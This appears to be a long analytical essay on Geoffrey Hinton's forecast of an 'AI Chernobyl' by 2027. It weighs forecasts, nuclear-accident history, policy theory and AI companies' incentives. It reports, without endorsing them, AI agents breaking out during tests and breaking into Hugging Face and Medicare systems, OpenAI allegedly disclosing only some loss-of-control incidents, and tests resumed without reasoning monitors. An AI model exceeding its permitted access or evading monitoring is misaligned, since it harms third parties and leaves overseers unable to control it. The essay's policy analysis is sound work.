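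Traders on Manifold were far more worried. In October 2025, they saw a 45% chance that AI would directly cause an incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2027. A software failure that affects many companies could easily cause $1 billion in losses without anyone losing electricity. The market also had only 71 participants, who were betting play money.

The odds depend on how large a disaster must be to count. In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction before 2032 that caused 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only 40% for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Neither question counts disasters that a person ordered the AI to cause, according to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*.

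Two forecasting questions about attacks have closed, both with the answer no. In Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), 84 forecasters gave a 1% chance that such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. In a RAND Forecasting Initiative question covering 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026, the final estimate from 67 forecasters was 4%. Little time remained when they made that estimate, so the outcome is more informative. No attack qualified, although a two-hour outage or $1 million in losses would have been enough. But the question excluded attacks by criminals without ties to a state and attacks in Poland, which is not a G20 member.

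A Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's, produced a much gloomier result. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that the 272 experts gave catastrophic outcomes by 2030 a more than 10% chance in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the combined chance. The study also counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as catastrophic, alongside a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a respondent could have had in mind something quite unlike a blackout.

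Insurers have mostly tried to estimate the cost of such an incident. In 2015 Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described a hypothetical cyberattack that cuts power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. The losses range from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer finds these figures hard to believe, since the scenario affects about twice as many people as the 2003 blackout but costs at least 24 times as much. A large estimated loss is a reason to prepare for an attack, but it doesn't help predict when one will happen.

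The chance that either of the two proposed tests is met by the end of 2027 seems to be about 5%, and an estimate above 10% would be hard to justify. Most of that chance comes from the power grid test, because payments would stop across a whole country for a week only if several separate systems failed and stayed down. The estimate would rise quickly if an AI agent disrupted a real power company's equipment, even briefly.

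### Earlier warnings and Hinton's record

Hinton was not the first to use the comparison. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for AI safety, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of an AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate AI. The remark is second-hand and anonymous. It also gives no date, so it supports Hinton's view of what a disaster might achieve more than it supports his timing.

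Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, has instead warned of a disaster like the Hindenburg airship fire of 1937, which destroyed public confidence in airships. His comparison suggests that a disaster could lead people to abandon AI, whereas Hinton expects one to make governments control it. Similar comparisons by three prominent people are weak evidence that such a disaster is likely, since the three read the same news and may have influenced one another.

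Hinton's best-known prediction with a deadline has not come true. In 2016 he said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better than radiologists at their work within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, their number grew by about 55% between 2016 and 2025. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

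He had overlooked that radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and that hospitals need approval, insurance and new procedures before they can hand a task to AI. Attackers need no approval, and a single success would prove Hinton right, so the same obstacles will not slow them down. But they face others, such as unfamiliar controllers and operators who can restore the supply by hand. Hinton has also erred in the opposite direction. Until about 2023, he thought that AI more intelligent than people was decades away. His record is a reason to give his dates less weight, but not to assume that they are always too early.

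A more general objection is that Hinton's expertise is in neural networks, while the starting rate depends on how grids and banks fail. The best reply is that specialists in those systems gained their experience before capable AI agents existed, and Hinton may be better placed to judge how quickly the agents will improve. AISI has repeatedly underestimated AI hacking ability, which shows how easily projections from the recent past can go wrong.

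That reply supports a higher multiplier, but it does not show when an incident would happen. Some people who know the threatened systems well share Hinton's concern. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios he worries that AI will help adversaries cut power faster and perhaps also disable the backup systems.

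## Whether a disaster makes governments regulate

Antipov reports that Hinton sees one possible benefit in the disaster he predicts: it could be a turning point in how governments treat AI safety. Leaders would certainly notice a week without working banks, but it is much less certain that they would respond with rules that reduce the danger.

Madsen reports that Hinton likens the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island. Nuclear history is therefore a good test of his claim, and it supports him only in part.

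### The accidents of 1979 and 1986

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then failed to close. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also misread their other instruments, decided that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

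The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray. The plant's owner played down the accident at first, and Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters the same day that the company had misled officials about how complex the situation was.

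A warning about an earlier incident could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the water. That reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

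On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had disabled several safety systems and let the reactor's power fall to a level at which its design made it unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped up the nuclear reaction, and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and another 28 staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people out of contaminated areas.

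Soviet officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant, and said nothing in public for nearly three days. They announced the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The concealment began years before the explosion. Soviet engineers had known about the problem with the control rods since at least 1983, but nobody had explained it to the reactor's operators.

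### What each accident changed

Within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October 1979 and put most of the blame on training, management and attitudes to safety, both at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and at the company that ran the plant. The NRC held back new operating licences for months and required better training and emergency plans. Congress did not adopt Kemeny's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

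The power companies reacted almost as quickly. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every American nuclear plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that competitors agreed to this because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and has since resigned, argues that AI companies should adopt the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow, careful planning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

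On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two international conventions. One, a direct response to the Soviet silence, requires countries to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation may cross a border. The other sets out how countries request and give help. In 1989 plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants under a system similar to the American institute's. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until June 1994. It requires members to report on their reactors and answer other members' questions, but it contains no penalties.

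The smaller accident therefore led to substantial reform in the United States within nine months, although it killed nobody. That counts against the idea that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl can make governments regulate. But the American reforms did not make Soviet reactors safer, and countries agreed on international rules only after the larger accident. The safety rules took far longer than the notification rules. If an AI disaster occurred on the last day of 2027 and diplomats worked at the pace of the 1980s and 1990s, they would adopt a notification treaty in about May 2028 and a safety treaty in early 2036. AI models change so quickly that a treaty drafted over eight years could be obsolete before it was finished.

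### Why attention is not enough

Governments agreed on the notification treaty quickly, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject in January 1985. They had not used the guidelines as a basis for binding rules before Chernobyl, but afterward diplomats could work from them.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, describes this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argues that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently, so specialists may spend years refining a proposal that no politician wants. Occasionally a problem becomes urgent while a suitable proposal exists and the politics are favourable, which opens a short "policy window" when a law can pass. Someone, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, still has to bring the proposal to the people in power and persuade them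 that it solves the problem.

A focusing event, such as a sudden disaster, can create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland stresses in *After Disaster* (1997) that the public and policymakers learn about such an event at almost the same time. Officials and companies usually hear of a problem first and can describe it in a way that suits them. They lose that advantage when a disaster is sudden and public, and groups that have wanted change for years get attention.

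Birkland found that a disaster's effect on policy depends heavily on whether organised groups are pressing for prevention. American earthquakes led to serious debate about prevention because engineers and seismologists had organised and had proposals. Hurricanes did at least as much damage, but no comparable group was pressing for prevention, and Congress talked mostly about relief money. His best example of an event that broke a deadlock is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about oil-spill bills for about 14 years, and it passed a strict law 17 months after the spill.

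The window for passing a law closes when politicians believe they have dealt with the problem, when a new crisis replaces it or when people learn what a solution would cost. So groups that oppose a law often need only delay it. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The gun-control movement was organised, and senators had a bill to extend background checks, which most Americans supported. Four months later the bill won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The theft of 147 million people's personal data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 led to hearings and a large settlement, but Congress passed no general law on data security.

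A disaster can also lead to a bad law. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately closed its oldest reactors and set a date for closing the rest. Coal-fired power stations replaced much of the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Germany's response meets Hinton's test because its leaders clearly took the danger seriously, but it probably caused deaths.

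### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents are an early test of the theory. They were sudden and some were shocking, but they did little lasting harm, and the public did not hear about several of them until months later.

Australia changed its policy most clearly. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 Andrew Charlton, a government minister, said existing agencies and regulators would handle AI safety together. He did not yet know about the previous month's Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November, after learning of the breach, the government announced it would create a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks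 of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

Australia's position on the same question was recorded twice, four months apart, with one incident in between. Such a comparison is rare, and it is good evidence that a modest breach can change policy. The breach was not the only cause, because by July the Attorney-General's Department was already listing a planned law that would make AI companies responsible for building in safety, which ministers could then strengthen. Much of the new plan is still tentative. The official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider" mandatory reporting, and a new offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from doing harm is only an option. The new laws are expected to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps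 up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test the models.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit relies on a general law against unfair business practices and on the much older idea of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The order matters much more than the fines, which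 would mean little to OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. It further alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports that OpenAI has published. If OpenAI did withhold most of the incidents, its conduct resembles the silence about the stuck valve in Ohio more than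 the Soviet cover-up, because other developers lost the chance to learn from dozens of near misses.

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, but has been slow to act under it. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office asked both companies for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December the European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the breakouts, because it exempts research and both companies' agents broke out during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their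 internal research.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations appeal

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting, and commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

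The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. The two companies whose agents broke into outside systems both signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Moonshot did not sign either, although attackers can run its open models without anyone monitoring them.

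Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a broader appeal at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted more openness about near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

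The Secretary-General's deadline falls in November 2027, a few weeks before the end of the period in Hinton's warning. A Secretary-General can ask for a framework but cannot impose one, and even after Chernobyl the nuclear safety convention took eight years. An agreement like the nuclear notification treaty, which took five months, is more realistic because the Paris Call's signatories have already agreed in principle to share alerts about serious incidents.

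The incidents have led to few binding rules in Washington. In September, Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). His administration has also resisted state AI laws, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Hinton therefore seems right not to count on Trump, but Trump's resistance is a serious weakness in Hinton's hope for regulation, given Washington's power over the leading companies.

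Kingdon's theory explains this mixed record quite well. Americans who want stricter rules have a ready proposal and an organised group. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used the Hugging Face incident to argue for mandatory incident reporting, guaranteed access for independent auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), he urges Congress to act before an AI system causes serious harm, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs would. But neither the president nor a congressional majority wants such a law. In Australia the government itself wanted one, and a much smaller breach was enough.

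The best argument for Hinton's view is that a large disaster might change the politics in Washington. But by early December, none of the governments that responded to the incidents had added a requirement that companies must meet before releasing a model.

### If governments blame the hackers

Even if Hinton's forecast came true in every detail, a government might blame a blackout on whoever launched the attack and pay little attention to the AI model that made it possible. The 凤凰网 report of his warning already describes the attack this way, mentioning only hackers.

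Two American precedents suggest how governments would respond to such an incident. Specialists had recommended mandatory reliability standards for the power grid since the late 1990s, and Congress made them law in 2005, after the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada. In May 2021, after criminals attacked its computers, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Within three weeks the government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity requirements for pipelines. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules.

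These disasters led governments to regulate the companies that had suffered the failure. After an AI-assisted blackout, the easiest law to pass would probably be a stricter security standard for power companies. It would be worth having, and it might do more to prevent another blackout than any rule about AI. But Hinton wants companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models differently, and this standard would not make them do that.

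Chernobyl also shows how long a misleading account of the cause can last. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told experts in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules, and the experts largely accepted this. An international advisory group corrected the account only in 1992, giving much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to tell operators about it. In an AI disaster, the model's role could be underestimated as the reactor's was, because it would be harder to see than a hacker's and the developer would have reasons not to draw attention to it.

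Hinton's supporters can reply that governments often regulate a tool while blaming the person who used it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US aviation regulator made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors, even though the hijackers were clearly responsible. Regulating AI in this way would require investigators to show that an attack depended on a particular model, which may be impossible if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

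### Militarisation, secrecy and disasters that are too large

A disaster could also lead governments to get involved in AI in ways that make it more dangerous. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the National Security Agency secretly relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A government that blamed Russia or China for a blackout would have a strong motive to build better hacking models and to classify what it knew about them. Guterres told the Security Council that wars have already become testing grounds for AI that selects targets. Australia withheld the full report of its review even after a breach with minor effects, apparently for national security reasons.

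The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies at the time of Chernobyl in 1986, but both signed the conventions on nuclear accident notification and assistance on the day they opened for signature. They could do this because the disaster was an accident and each side could imagine having the next one. Governments would find it much easier to cooperate after a failure caused by an AI agent acting without anyone's direction than after an attack by a rival state. Hinton's hope therefore depends partly on which kind of disaster happens, and a directed attack seems the more likely cause of a large blackout.

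Some of the people who fear AI most think it is reckless to rely on a disaster to prompt regulation, because nobody can choose how severe it will be. Hinton's scenarios are severe enough to frighten leaders but mild enough to recover from. A more capable system might not cause a recoverable disaster first, and the first disaster that governments took seriously could be irreversible.

In most industries small accidents are far more common than large ones, so some recoverable harm would probably come before a disaster. The incidents of 2026 fit that pattern. Such early warnings help only if the danger grows slowly enough for governments to react between incidents, and AI abilities sometimes jump. On AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI's models went from constant failure to reliable success within a year, which is less time than a parliament usually needs to pass a law.

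### Rules that came without a disaster

Governments sometimes regulate a technology before it causes a disaster. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of combining DNA from different species, and the US government issued safety guidelines the next year, although nobody had been hurt. Governments also passed AI laws before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, after the European Commission proposed it in 2021. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents.

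These AI laws did not prevent the break-ins, as Hinton could point out, and the research exemption in the European law may turn out to be a large loophole. But an imperfect law can still make a later response faster. The AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic within months because it already existed and had powers, whereas Australia has to create its regulator first.

If the chance of an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027 is about 5%, even a disaster certain to produce good rules would add at most five percentage points to the chance of having them. So anyone who wants governments to regulate AI in the next few years has to persuade them mostly with incidents like those of 2026.

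## Whether AI companies put profit before safety

Hinton doubts that AI developers will hold back without government regulation. He said that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman "understand the risks, and they don't give a s***" and would rather have the money, according to International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026). He presented this as his opinion, adding, "That's my belief."

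The accusation is that the three know AI is dangerous and do not care, and that their companies build and release AI faster than is safe because it pays. The companies could behave that way even if their leaders were worried, because each may race only to keep up with the others. The companies' conduct is also easier to check than their leaders' motives, because outsiders can look for things a company gave up for safety, such as months of sales.

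None of the three appears to have answered Hinton in public, but all of them had already spoken about the risks of AI. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk has given similar warnings since 2014. Zuckerberg called such warnings "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. If Zuckerberg sincerely thinks the danger is small, he isn't showing the indifference Hinton alleges, though his judgement may be poor.

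### Why two worried companies may both race

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down for extra safety work or to race ahead. In this table a higher number is a better result for the company, and A's number comes first:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 points by slowing down too, but 4 by racing, because it can take B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A therefore gains a point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when the executives aren't greedy.

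An enforced common rule can make slowing down the better choice for each company. If a regulator takes two points from any company that races, racing against a rival that slows down yields 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 for slowing down. Racing against another racer yields 0, which is worse than the 1 for slowing down. Both companies therefore slow down, and neither incurs the penalty. If the regulator catches only some violations, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the one-point gain from racing. A penalty of four points works only if that chance is above 25%, so the regulator needs to know a good deal about what happens inside the companies.

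Companies could also restrain each other without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down until the other cheats, and then races in every later round. Cheating gains a company one point now and loses it one in each later round, so it brings no net gain on average if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. But a company may believe that whoever first achieves recursive self-improvement will pull ahead for good. It would then expect few further rounds and have little reason to slow down.

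Zuckerberg in effect disputes the numbers in the table. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, he argues that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, which gives developers a "strong natural incentive" to make agents safe. He also counts on legal liability to encourage safety. If lost customers and lawsuits took two points from a racing company, they would have the same effect as the regulator's penalty.

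That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and most victims of a blackout would never have chosen the AI that caused it. Liability covers such victims in principle, and California's suit against OpenAI is an early test. However, a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so once the likely damage is large enough to bankrupt it, liability gives it no further reason to prevent greater damage.

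### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Days later Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some development.

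Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

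That puts the danger between March and September 2027, within Hinton's forecast period. But Amodei was describing what agents might be able to do, whereas Hinton predicted that a disaster would happen.

Amodei proposed that every leading company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Companies may need official permission to agree on those limits, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore wants an American antitrust waiver, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

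Altman and Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He accepted that focusing more on safety would have a cost but thought it would be worth it (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

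These statements are weak evidence of concern for the public, though they seem to contradict Hinton, who accused both men of not caring. In the table, even a company that cares only about itself prefers a joint slowdown, worth 3, to a race, worth 2. A company also gives up very little by supporting a common slowdown until somebody enforces one.

Zuckerberg refused to join calls for a coordinated approach, saying that each company should make sure its own technology is safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). In October, Forlini reported that Meta had caught up with the leading developers (*Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026). Forlini argued that this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because such efforts fail if one party does not comply. That is a good argument against a voluntary agreement, but a law could bind Meta without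 Zuckerberg's consent.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the warnings. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, weeks after saying that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. He called the executives who give such warnings irresponsible and suspected them of "ulterior reasons", Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

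Huang also has a financial interest, because a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. At a summit in Scotland that month, he told developers, "If it's not ready, just hold it back," while forecasting that chip sales would double, according to *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026). His interest doesn't make him wrong, but his figure of zero refers to the end of the world, while Hinton's Chernobyl is a disaster from which people could recover. Huang could therefore be right about extinction without weakening Hinton's forecast.

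The economist Dean Baker also distrusts the executives. *The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026) compares them to a fertiliser company that announces its product causes cancer and keeps making it. Baker argues that they would close their companies if they believed their own warnings. The comparison leaves out competition. Closing the fertiliser company would take its harmful product off the market, but closing an AI company may simply leave the market to its rivals. Still, one fewer leading developer would probably slow the race somewhat, so Baker's challenge has some force.

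In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the warnings cannot be a trick to raise share prices, because many of the executives gave them before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is convincing evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't clear the executives of Hinton's charge. If Altman and Musk believe their own warnings, they have more to explain when their companies take risks.

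### What the companies have given up

There is little public evidence about spending on safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, which is too vague for an outsider to check. OpenAI made a more precise promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team working on this never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic.

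In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Two years later xAI released a leading model, Grok 4, without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish, and did not publish one until the following month. We would expect this if Hinton's accusation were true, but also if Musk believed the race would continue with or without him.

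Some decisions suggest that AI companies don't always put profit before safety. Zuckerberg says that Meta held back its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). A delay that long is expensive in a fast-moving market. Meta's delay supports his view, reported in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), that a company worried about safety can pause on its own. OpenAI's pause also had a cost, but it came after the company's agents had broken into other people's systems.

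OpenAI's earlier conduct is harder to defend. It resumed its hacking tests after the July outage without switching on the monitors that read agents' reasoning. Carelessness may explain this as well as greed does, but monitoring costs money and slows work, so commercial pressure encourages that sort of carelessness. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it gives its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, less than three months after Altman endorsed a slower pace. Altman did not break his word by releasing it, because Amodei's proposal allows companies to keep training models as long as they take enough time to make them safe. But there is no agreed measure of "enough", so nobody can tell whether a company is keeping its promise.

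### What former employees say

On 5 October three former researchers testified before the New York City Council, two of them under subpoena. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Coxon blamed a start-up culture of moving fast and fixing things later. Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people no longer check it very carefully.

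Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said developers are at unusual risk of believing they have solved a safety problem when they have only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". When he left in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement to make this promise. His willingness to lose so much money is good evidence that he is sincere.

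Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. He had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Turner testified that Google signed the contract while he was still waiting for their evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk from AI is.

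Former staff know how their companies work, but people who resign in protest are not typical employees. Those who stay may be less worried, or may have valuable shares to protect. The testimony is more useful as evidence of specific practices, such as unchecked code, than of what an executive privately cares about. Coxon posted that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. That supports Hinton's claim that the industry understands the danger, though Coxon had not worked for Musk or Zuckerberg.

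### Anthropic's warnings and its stock-market listing

Hinton did not include Amodei in his accusation, but Anthropic faces the same commercial pressures. Investors bought its shares in a stock-market offering in November. Kennedy writes that it has not yet made a net profit and has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to grow very quickly, which makes a long pause harder to afford. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' profits, but this does not require them to put safety first.

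Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors do testing that Anthropic already does. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, though a rule that helps Anthropic can also make the public safer.

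Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and its rivals copy its methods. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, made the day Amodei announced it, is an example. He asks researchers who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for safety.

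Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In the table's terms, Anthropic races and tries to persuade the other players to be more careful. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so it is very hard to show that the company has reduced the danger overall. Its record is mixed, since it disclosed its agents' break-ins but had not noticed them at the time.

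### The argument from China

Anthropic's other reason for continuing is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Amodei was already arguing in January, Semafor reported, that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In the November essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

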